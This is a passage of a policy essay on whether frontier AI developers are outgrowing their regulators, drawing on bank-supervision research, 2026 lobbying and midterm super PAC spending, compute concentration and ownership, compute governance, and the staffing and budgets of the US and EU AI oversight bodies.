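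To find out how much attention large banks need, Eisenbach and colleagues estimated how hours and size together affect a bank's risk of getting into trouble the following year. In their model, the hours needed to reach a given level of safety are

$$H = k A^{\alpha}$$

where $A$ is the bank's assets and $k$ depends on how risky the bank is and how safe the supervisor wants it to be. Their estimate of $\alpha$ was about 0.6, though it ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 depending on how they defined trouble. At 0.6, a bank with 10% more assets needs only about 6% more hours. The table shows what this means if a $10 billion bank needs 1,000 hours.

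| Bank's assets | Hours needed if elasticity is 1 | Hours needed if elasticity is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $20 billion | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| $1 trillion | 100,000 | 15,800 |

Supervising ten banks of $10 billion each would take 10,000 hours, while supervising one bank of $100 billion would take 4,000. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore warn that breaking up big banks would make banking riskier unless supervisors got many more staff.

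If the same elasticity applied to AI, a developer that doubled in size every year for ten years would be about 1,000 times as large but would need only 64 times as much supervision. Its regulator would still have to grow by about 52% a year. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about 50% in total over several years.

There are good reasons not to apply the 0.6 figure directly to AI. Part of the saving may come from large banks being safer because they spread their loans over more borrowers, whereas a larger AI model is probably more dangerous than a smaller one, since it can do more. Banks also file standardised accounts, and a supervisor who has learned to read them can use that skill for years. Still, the study shows that a regulator doesn't always have to grow as fast as the firms it supervises, at least when those firms let inspectors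 in.

### What closer supervision achieves

Supervisors spend the most time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would suggest that supervision does almost nothing. The Federal Reserve rates banks from 1 (safest) to 5, and a bank rated 3 gets nearly four times as many supervisory hours as a bank of the same size rated 1.

Eisenbach and colleagues estimated the effect of supervision by using differences in supervisory hours that were unrelated to a bank's own health. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more, and a small, healthy bank gets less in the year after an examination. They estimate that doubling a bank's hours cuts its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For the riskiest banks, the cut is about 8 points. They also estimate a cut of about 1 point in the chance of failure,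 which can't hold for a typical bank because the average chance is only 0.5%.

Eisenbach and colleagues also calculated how long the Federal Reserve took to catch up after the crisis. Banks became riskier just as it began supervising more of them, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. By 2009 the shortage of supervisors' time was more than 50% worse than in 2006, and it did not return to its earlier level until 2014. In the meantime, supervisors roughly doubled their hours at large banks and cut those at small ones by more than 20%. They estimate that about 10% fewer banks would have got into trouble if the Federal Reserve had employed its 2014 staff in 2007. Most regulators would probably have taken longer to catch up, because the Federal Reserve pays its supervisors out of its own income and does not have to ask Congress for the money.

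Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the boundaries of Federal Reserve districts to test the effect of extra supervisory attention. The boundaries of the twelve districts date from 1913, and supervisors in each district pay special attention to its largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the St. Louis district had assets of $26 billion, compared with $2.6 trillion for the largest in the New York district. A medium-sized bank can therefore be a top priority in one district and a low priority in another.

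Between 2006 and 2014, supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on the top five or so banks in each district as the banks' size, complexity and risk would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones in other districts that were not near the top there. The closely supervised banks had 15 to 25% fewer bad loans and steadier earnings, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly, which counts against the common objection that supervision holds businesses back.

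However, this comparison excludes the largest banks because there are no similar banks to match them with. The study therefore can't show whether a $2.6 trillion bank has outgrown its supervisors, which is the case that matters most here. Hirtle and colleagues also acknowledge that differences they could not measure, such as the quality of supervisors in each district, might explain some of the result.

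Studies using other methods also link supervision to lower risk-taking by banks. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, describes research in which banks reduced their risks after public enforcement actions, and Hirtle and colleagues cite studies in which banks took more risks after a nearby supervisory office closed. Federal Reserve economists did much of this work with confidential records, so outsiders can't easily check it.

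A shortage of staff can therefore do damage, and hiring more can repair some of it. But bank supervisors already have access to internal records and can restrict the growth of a bank that ignores their instructions. Extra inspectors would achieve much less at an agency without those powers.

### Lobbying by AI companies

The evidence on AI firms is newer and cruder. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned the industry's influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation or keep it weak.

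Seventeen interviews can show how influence might work, but not how common or successful it is. The AI Accountability Lab's later count of 249 cases gave the claim broader support, though it too recorded attempts more than results.

Lobbying budgets have risen quickly since then. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to slightly more than $3 million. Both were still far behind Meta, an established technology firm that spent about $26 million in 2025. The increases fit what Cowgill and colleagues found about firms that open a lobbying office and then keep it, but they don't show what the spending achieved.

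### The 2026 midterm elections

The largest known sums went into the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks did most of the AI-related spending. The table relies on Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

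| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit but barred it from using the money on elections |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
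| Spending on Alex Bores, a candidate in New York | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in favour |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties. Stan (2026) explained in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it.

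Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November. That total excludes state elections, where both sides also spent money, according to Chenoweth (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a friendlier candidate.

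After that, the networks became more cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On election night, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

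Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with results by the next morning and found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine. These figures combine the two industries, so they are weaker evidence about AI alone. The super PACs won every race that White (2026) classed as a foregone conclusion in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, but those wins are little evidence of influence.

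The 2026 midterms are a poor test of whether AI money can buy political influence, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that it was clearly not working. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how Democrats won control of Congress in a year of public anger about data centres. Many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost anyway. AI money also backed both sides of the argument about regulation.

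The main purpose of the spending may be to deter legislators rather than to win elections. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might drop a bill, and nobody would record that as a victory for the industry. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, which it can use to threaten others. The votes and bills of the next Congress will be better evidence of the spending's influence than the election results.

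The campaign showed that how easily firms can buy influence depends on voters as well as on the firms' wealth. Once the public noticed the issue, an industry endorsement could harm a candidate. Sam Peltzman's theory predicts such resistance when an industry asks for something that costs many people a lot.

### When developers ask for regulation

In late 2026 leading developers, including OpenAI, publicly asked for regulation. A firm that had outgrown its regulator would seem to have no reason to ask for this unless it expected to benefit from the rules.

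On one reading, large AI developers would benefit from regulation because it would keep out start-ups, as George Stigler's theory suggests. A national law could also replace stricter state laws, as Leading the Future wants, so calling for federal regulation can be a way to seek less regulation overall. Public anger also gives developers a reason to propose mild rules before legislators write harsh ones.

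The other reading is that many people at these companies really think the technology is dangerous. Competition makes it hard for one developer to slow down alone, so a developer that wants to be careful has good reason to want a law that binds everyone. Amodei and Anthropic also put money into a cause that much of the industry opposed.

A rule's details help to distinguish these motives. California's 2025 law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep start-ups out. Anthropic endorsed the law before it passed. Its endorsement is only weak evidence against the cynical reading, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and the law mostly made its competitors do the same.

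OpenAI's position in late 2026 deserves some suspicion, partly because Sam Altman has been inconsistent over time. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors to a campaign for light regulation. His donations were personal, but they are a stronger signal than a public statement because they cost him money.

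Private lobbying would be even more revealing. If developers praise a bill in public while their lobbyists ask for exemptions, records of proposed amendments may show it. The most convincing sign of real concern would be a developer that supports giving a regulator the power to stop the developer's next model, and keeps supporting it when it is ahead of its competitors and has a model ready to sell.

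## How much capital and compute AI firms hold, and what it gives them

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (data centres, chips and other long-lived assets) from July to September 2026, up 84% in a year, according to company results added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more every hour than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional races.

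### Spending, revenue and valuations

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the best-known hyperscalers, companies that own data centres at the largest scale and rent them out. Meta builds at a similar scale, but mostly for itself.

| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
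| Microsoft | About $45 billion (the total minus the other three) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals are only a rough guide to spending on AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion. But the table omits Oracle, which also builds data centres for AI developers, and it may omit projects that companies finance through partners. Meta, for instance, owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they open.

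The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Google said paying a European Commission fine had contributed to its shortfall of $9.1 billion. A company in this position may own far more than any regulator, but it still has to borrow or buy fewer chips to pay a fine of a few billion dollars.

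Much of this money goes to Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips and had sales of more than $200 billion in the financial year to January 2026. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

Frontier developers are smaller than the hyperscalers but have been growing much faster. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the filing it made before it listed on the stock market, as covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%,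 and that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares at $83 each, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The company therefore received about $79 billion before fees, more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year, in exchange for only about 5% of its shares.

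OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare because the two companies have counted sales through cloud companies differently. Both also sell their models directly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and then pays the cloud company, whereas before 2026 OpenAI counted only its 20% share. Under these methods, if a customer paid $100 for a model on a partner's cloud, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI would record $20, even if both kept the same amount.

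### Who owns compute and who uses it

Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that could do the same amount of calculation.

Governments and universities used to own most of the largest AI machines. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 of them for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but such a large shift is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

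Ownership among companies is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google owns the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself.

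OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates chip use separately from chip ownership. The figures below are for December 2025, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | Best estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
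| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than 40% of the around 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates were in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% between them. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to systems with little connection to frontier models, such as those that choose posts for Instagram users.

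The leading AI developers' share of the world's compute is rising, but the evidence is thin because OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its power capacity over several years. According to Epoch AI, that capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Newer chips also do more with each watt, so OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. A popular claim that the leading developers' compute triples every year while the world's doubles also implies a rising share, but it has weaker support. It comes from an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, in which the host, Dwarkesh Patel, said that this was "maybe" the trend in electrical power.

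Public machines are much smaller. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 320 times the compute of Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public AI machine, which has 5,448 chips of roughly H100 strength. It had about 70 times the compute of JUPITER, the EU's largest, which has around 24,000 chips, and some 40 times that of the US government's El Capitan, which has about 44,000 of similar strength. El Capitan spends most of its time simulating nuclear weapons.

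All three governments plan to expand their compute. Britain wants twenty times as much public AI research compute by 2030. In 2025 the US Energy Department announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. A separate American programme gives academics access to compute, some of which companies donate. The EU hopes to support up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the five together would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI used in 2025.

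These ratios exaggerate the problem for evaluators, because testing a model takes far less compute than training it. A public body with a few thousand chips can run many tests if the developer gives it access. But it couldn't train a comparable model to check the developer's claims about its methods. A government that wanted to replace a frontier developer with a public one would have to rent or seize private compute.

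### How capital turns into compute and back again

Developers turn capital into compute through contracts they often sign years in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. This equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Long contracts are much cheaper than renting at short notice, so a developer that investors trust pays less for the same chips than a newcomer does. Heavy demand also raises prices for everyone else. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by around 30% during 2026. A university or public evaluator with a fixed budget could therefore rent almost a quarter less compute, which widened the gap between its resources and those of AI firms.

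AI firms turn compute into models by running many experiments, most of which the public never sees. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The developer learns something from each failed or unreleased run that a regulator can't learn from the finished product, which widens the knowledge gap between them.

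The gap may widen further as AI does more of the research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that its models would help build their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to competitors if it fails to do so. The amended filing says that the company may "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

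Developers then earn revenue by serving their models. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the August interview that renting compute costs about $10–15 million a year per megawatt of power, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving its models. A developer that rents 100 megawatts for $1.2 billion and earns $5 billion from them would have $3.8 billion left for salaries, research and training, enough to rent more than 300 further megawatts. A competitor whose models earn only $15 million per megawatt would have $0.3 billion left from the same amount of compute. The stronger developer can therefore outbid the weaker one for the next data centre. SpaceX has already leased compute to Anthropic, even though SpaceX develops its own models.

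The $50 million figure is a peak rather than an average, and it excludes the cost of research, so Anthropic could earn that much per megawatt and still make an operating loss. Revenue also creates strategic dependence, because a ban would hurt every hospital, bank or ministry that is a paying customer.

Finally, revenue attracts capital. A fast-growing company can sell a small stake for a very large sum, as Anthropic did, and use the money to grow further. More savers and pension funds then own its shares and lose money if a regulator punishes it.

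This last step can also help regulators. Anthropic could not sell shares to the public until the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, had declared its registration effective. The law required it to publish accounts and describe its risks, and much of what outsiders now know about its finances comes from that filing. Anthropic's need for capital therefore narrowed the knowledge gap. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so it requires companies to disclose dangers to the public mainly where those dangers might affect the share price.

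The cycle could stall at several points. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its compute even if customers leave, which they can do at any time. Contract discounts and lower prices for new models cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Construction can also fall behind. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

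Regulation can slow the cycle too. Dylan Patel argued that when developers hold back their best models, whether for safety reasons or because of a rule, their revenue per megawatt stalls and they can no longer outbid others. A regulator that can delay a release therefore has some influence over how fast a developer grows, which gives the developer more reason to fight the delay.

### Does the cycle end in a natural monopoly?

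An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Economists write this as

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

where $C$ is the cost of producing a quantity $Q$. Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion and serving each million customers costs another $1 billion. One developer can serve 20 million customers for $30 billion. Two developers with 10 million customers each would spend $40 billion, because both have to pay for training.

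The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may work like this. They add that a developer with more users collects more data, which improves its models and attracts still more users. They want governments to consider regulating prices, paying for public alternatives or supporting competitors. They think waiting is dangerous because a developer that had already become a monopolist would be better able to resist regulation, which is close to the claim that firms can outgrow their regulators.

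In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree for three reasons. They argue that building the world's best model is enormously expensive, but that followers can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost, because training methods improve and extra compute brings diminishing returns. For example, if a model's error rate is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is now the training compute, ten times as much compute cuts errors by only about 11%.

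Goldstein and Salib also think that user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a simulated environment and training reinforces whatever worked. Skilled engineers can build these environments without a billion users. Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power may be useful, since companies invest in new products partly because they expect to profit from them for a while.

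The evidence mostly supports the view that followers can catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models anyone can download had lagged the best closed models by four months since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since the previous October, but that doesn't yet suggest that the followers are falling out of reach of the leaders. But customers evidently pay a great deal for the newest models. Anthropic could hardly have earned several times what its compute cost if a model four months behind were good enough for most purposes.

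They also deliberately limit their conclusion to the market for models, leaving out chips and cloud computing, where a few companies own most of the capacity. Even there they see some competition, since Google's own chips now challenge Nvidia's.

The dispute matters less for regulators than it seems. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins, yet have huge revenues and are "immensely powerful". Competition would stop such companies from overcharging customers and make each one easier to replace, but it would not close the gaps in resources and knowledge between the companies and their regulators.

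### How much of the economy rests on AI investment

A government may hesitate to act against the whole industry even if it could easily replace one developer. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, about 3% of American GDP or almost 1% of world GDP.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Dylan Patel likewise said that AI infrastructure provided most of the country's growth that year.

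GDP counts only what a country produces, so spending on imported chips doesn't add to it. AI investment's contribution to growth also depends on how much the investment rises, not on how large it is. If AI investment goes from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year and everything it buys is made domestically, it adds about one percentage point to growth, or about half a point if half is imported. If it then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the next year. A government that relies on this boost needs the spending to keep rising, so a rule that only held it steady could look like an economic setback.

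Furman also noted that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have invested more. So the economy would have lost less than the 92% implies.

The stock market depends on AI even more heavily. Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many Americans hold these shares through their pensions. A regulator that hurt the industry's prospects would reduce their savings within hours, while the benefits of preventing an accident might never be visible.

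The companies also depend on one another. Google supplies compute to Anthropic under a commitment of about $121 billion, and also invests in and competes with the company. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would have to find other uses for its data centres and would lose money on its stake in Anthropic. Such ties make it riskier for a government to let a large developer fail, but they also make developers more dependent on the government. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that Washington might guarantee some of the borrowing for the company's data centres, then withdrew the remark the same day after widespread criticism. A company that needed such a guarantee would have to accept the government's conditions.

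### How to compare a firm with a state

Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at $1.5 trillion, roughly the GDP of Indonesia. Headlines often compare companies with countries this way, but it is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary. Market value is a stock, a total at one moment that reflects all the profits investors expect in the future, while GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in a single year.

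Market value can also change without any change in what a company can do. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 the next day, putting the company on course for a value of $2 trillion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its value had risen by about half a trillion dollars overnight, but it had no more chips, staff or cash than before. A high valuation helps a company raise money, as the share sale showed, but its owners could not sell all their shares at that price.

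Comparing revenue with GDP avoids that mistake but is still misleading, because GDP counts only value added, which is revenue minus whatever a firm bought from other firms. Suppose a farmer sells grain to a miller for $60, the miller sells flour to a baker for $100, and the baker sells bread for $150. Their revenues add up to $310, but the farmer adds $60 of value, the miller $40 and the baker $50, for a total of $150, the price of the bread.

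In 2002, the economists Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman compared corporations' value added with countries' GDP and found that 37 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations, with only two in the top 50. They were responding to a widely repeated claim that the number was 51, which was based on comparing sales with GDP.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute from other companies that quarter, so its value added was at most $11.96 billion, or about $48 billion a year, which is roughly the GDP of Latvia. The real figure must be lower because Anthropic also bought compute under long contracts. If its other purchases came to $6 billion that quarter, for example, its value added would be about $24 billion a year.

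| Measure | Anthropic, late 2026 | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Market value at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | A country's wealth; American households own more than $170 trillion |
| Annual rate of revenue | $68 billion | Another firm's revenue, if both keep their accounts in the same way |
| Annual rate of value added | Less than $48 billion | GDP |

Using value added also removes most of the accounting difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, because payments to cloud companies drop out.

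For a long legal fight, the fairest comparison is between the cash a company can spare and the regulator's budget. GDP is less useful here because it measures a whole economy, and a government can spend only what it taxes or borrows. A company can also concentrate its money on one dispute, while a government has to pay for pensions, schools and an army. But Anthropic has promised most of its future cash to suppliers, so it can spare much less than its $146.6 billion.

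### Compute as a lever for regulators

The same concentration may make frontier developers easier to regulate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms:

- It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable. A government can keep physical chips away from someone, but it can hardly stop people copying a file.
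- It is quantifiable, so officials can set limits and check them.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with very few companies able to design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits.

Sastry and colleagues describe how a state could use these properties. It could require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, keep an international register of chips, or steer compute towards beneficial research. It could also make the largest runs impossible without the consent of several parties. The authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable. Five of the 19 worked at OpenAI at the time.

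Regulators could start by monitoring AI firms' compute through cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies check who their largest customers are, record how much compute each one uses, and cut off those that break the law. They can measure a customer's use without reading its data or code. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a regulator could check their reports against those of their cloud providers. A small agency could learn a lot this way, because dealing with only about five companies would cover 71% of the world's AI compute.

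Legal powers can help regulators learn how much compute each AI firm uses. Epoch AI has studied the subject for years, but it has to infer Google DeepMind's figure from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and its range runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator with the right to demand records could ask the company for the figure.

However, cloud companies have conflicts of interest in policing AI developers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Google competes with it. A cloud company that reported a customer could lose tens of billions of dollars in business or gain an advantage over a competitor. Some developers are also becoming less dependent on cloud companies. Anthropic is building dedicated infrastructure, and OpenAI is developing chips. If developers no longer needed cloud companies, a regulator would lose its independent source of information about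 them, although the data centers would still be easy to find.

Also, only states with key suppliers inside their borders can control the supply of compute. The United States can give orders to Nvidia and the large American cloud companies, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Sastry and colleagues list further dangers. Detailed monitoring could expose trade secrets or private information, and a body that decided who may use compute would hold a great deal of power. People would try to evade the controls by smuggling chips or building separate supply chains. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with less compute, and some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much of it.

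Regulating compute also becomes less effective if a model's abilities depend less on one huge training run. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning after the initial training, and from letting a finished model spend longer on each problem. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. A rule that counts only the calculations in the main training run would miss some of these gains, and a model could become more capable after passing the check.

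The common threshold of $10^{26}$ operations shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. If an H100 performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, 8,000 of them would need roughly a year to reach it. All the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could reach it in about 40 hours. The threshold would still exclude most small companies, but it would do little to identify which of OpenAI's many runs deserved attention. A regulator could instead count a developer's total compute, which is harder to disguise, and then use its right of access to find out what the developer does with it.

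## Budgets, staff and enforcement: whether regulators have kept pace

The right to demand records is of little use to a regulator with nobody to read them, as the FCC found when it could not staff its inquiry into Western Electric's prices. The public bodies that monitor frontier developers are also small. Whether their small size supports the claim that firms can outgrow them depends on what they have to do and why they are small.

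### The American centre

Estimates of the annual budget of CAISSI, the American evaluator called CAISI until September 2026, range from $10 million to $15 million. They differ mostly because they count different things.

Congress provides the US center for AI safety with $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the 2026 total at $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund that covers two years. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, use $11 million as the base for the 2027 budget and ask for $28 million. IFP puts the same request at $27 million.

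The budget request would more than double the centre's budget but cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. The 2027 financial year began in October, but in November the AP still gave the centre's budget as $10 million.

IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. Most of this would pay for staff, with much less for compute. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and a full cost of $350,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million spent entirely on staff would pay for 28 people.

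IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. This comparison is weak, because testing whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The $84 million figure is better founded, because IFP spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with British staffing. Still, IFP plainly wants the centre to grow.

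The centre's leadership has been unstable as well. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could now soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

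AI companies seem to have caused little of this. The AP reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though OpenAI risked little by asking, since the centre can't order it to do anything. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. A government that can easily afford a bigger evaluator but doesn't fund one has made a political choice, as it did with the FCC's telephone bureau.

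The choice has caused problems. When Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability, the White House had to put together a task force in a hurry. According to IFP, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

### Brussels and London

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the EU AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began in August, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The two counts may use different dates or definitions.

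The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. Several months later, it had still not reported reaching the planned total of 160. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff.

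Pay is one obstacle to hiring. The Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million. Because the firms and the regulator are trying to hire the same few people, the firms' capital weakens the regulator even without lobbying.

The EU created other obstacles itself. The Commission hires only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. When Transformer reported, the Office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. According to Mätzler, the Office has since appointed the adviser.

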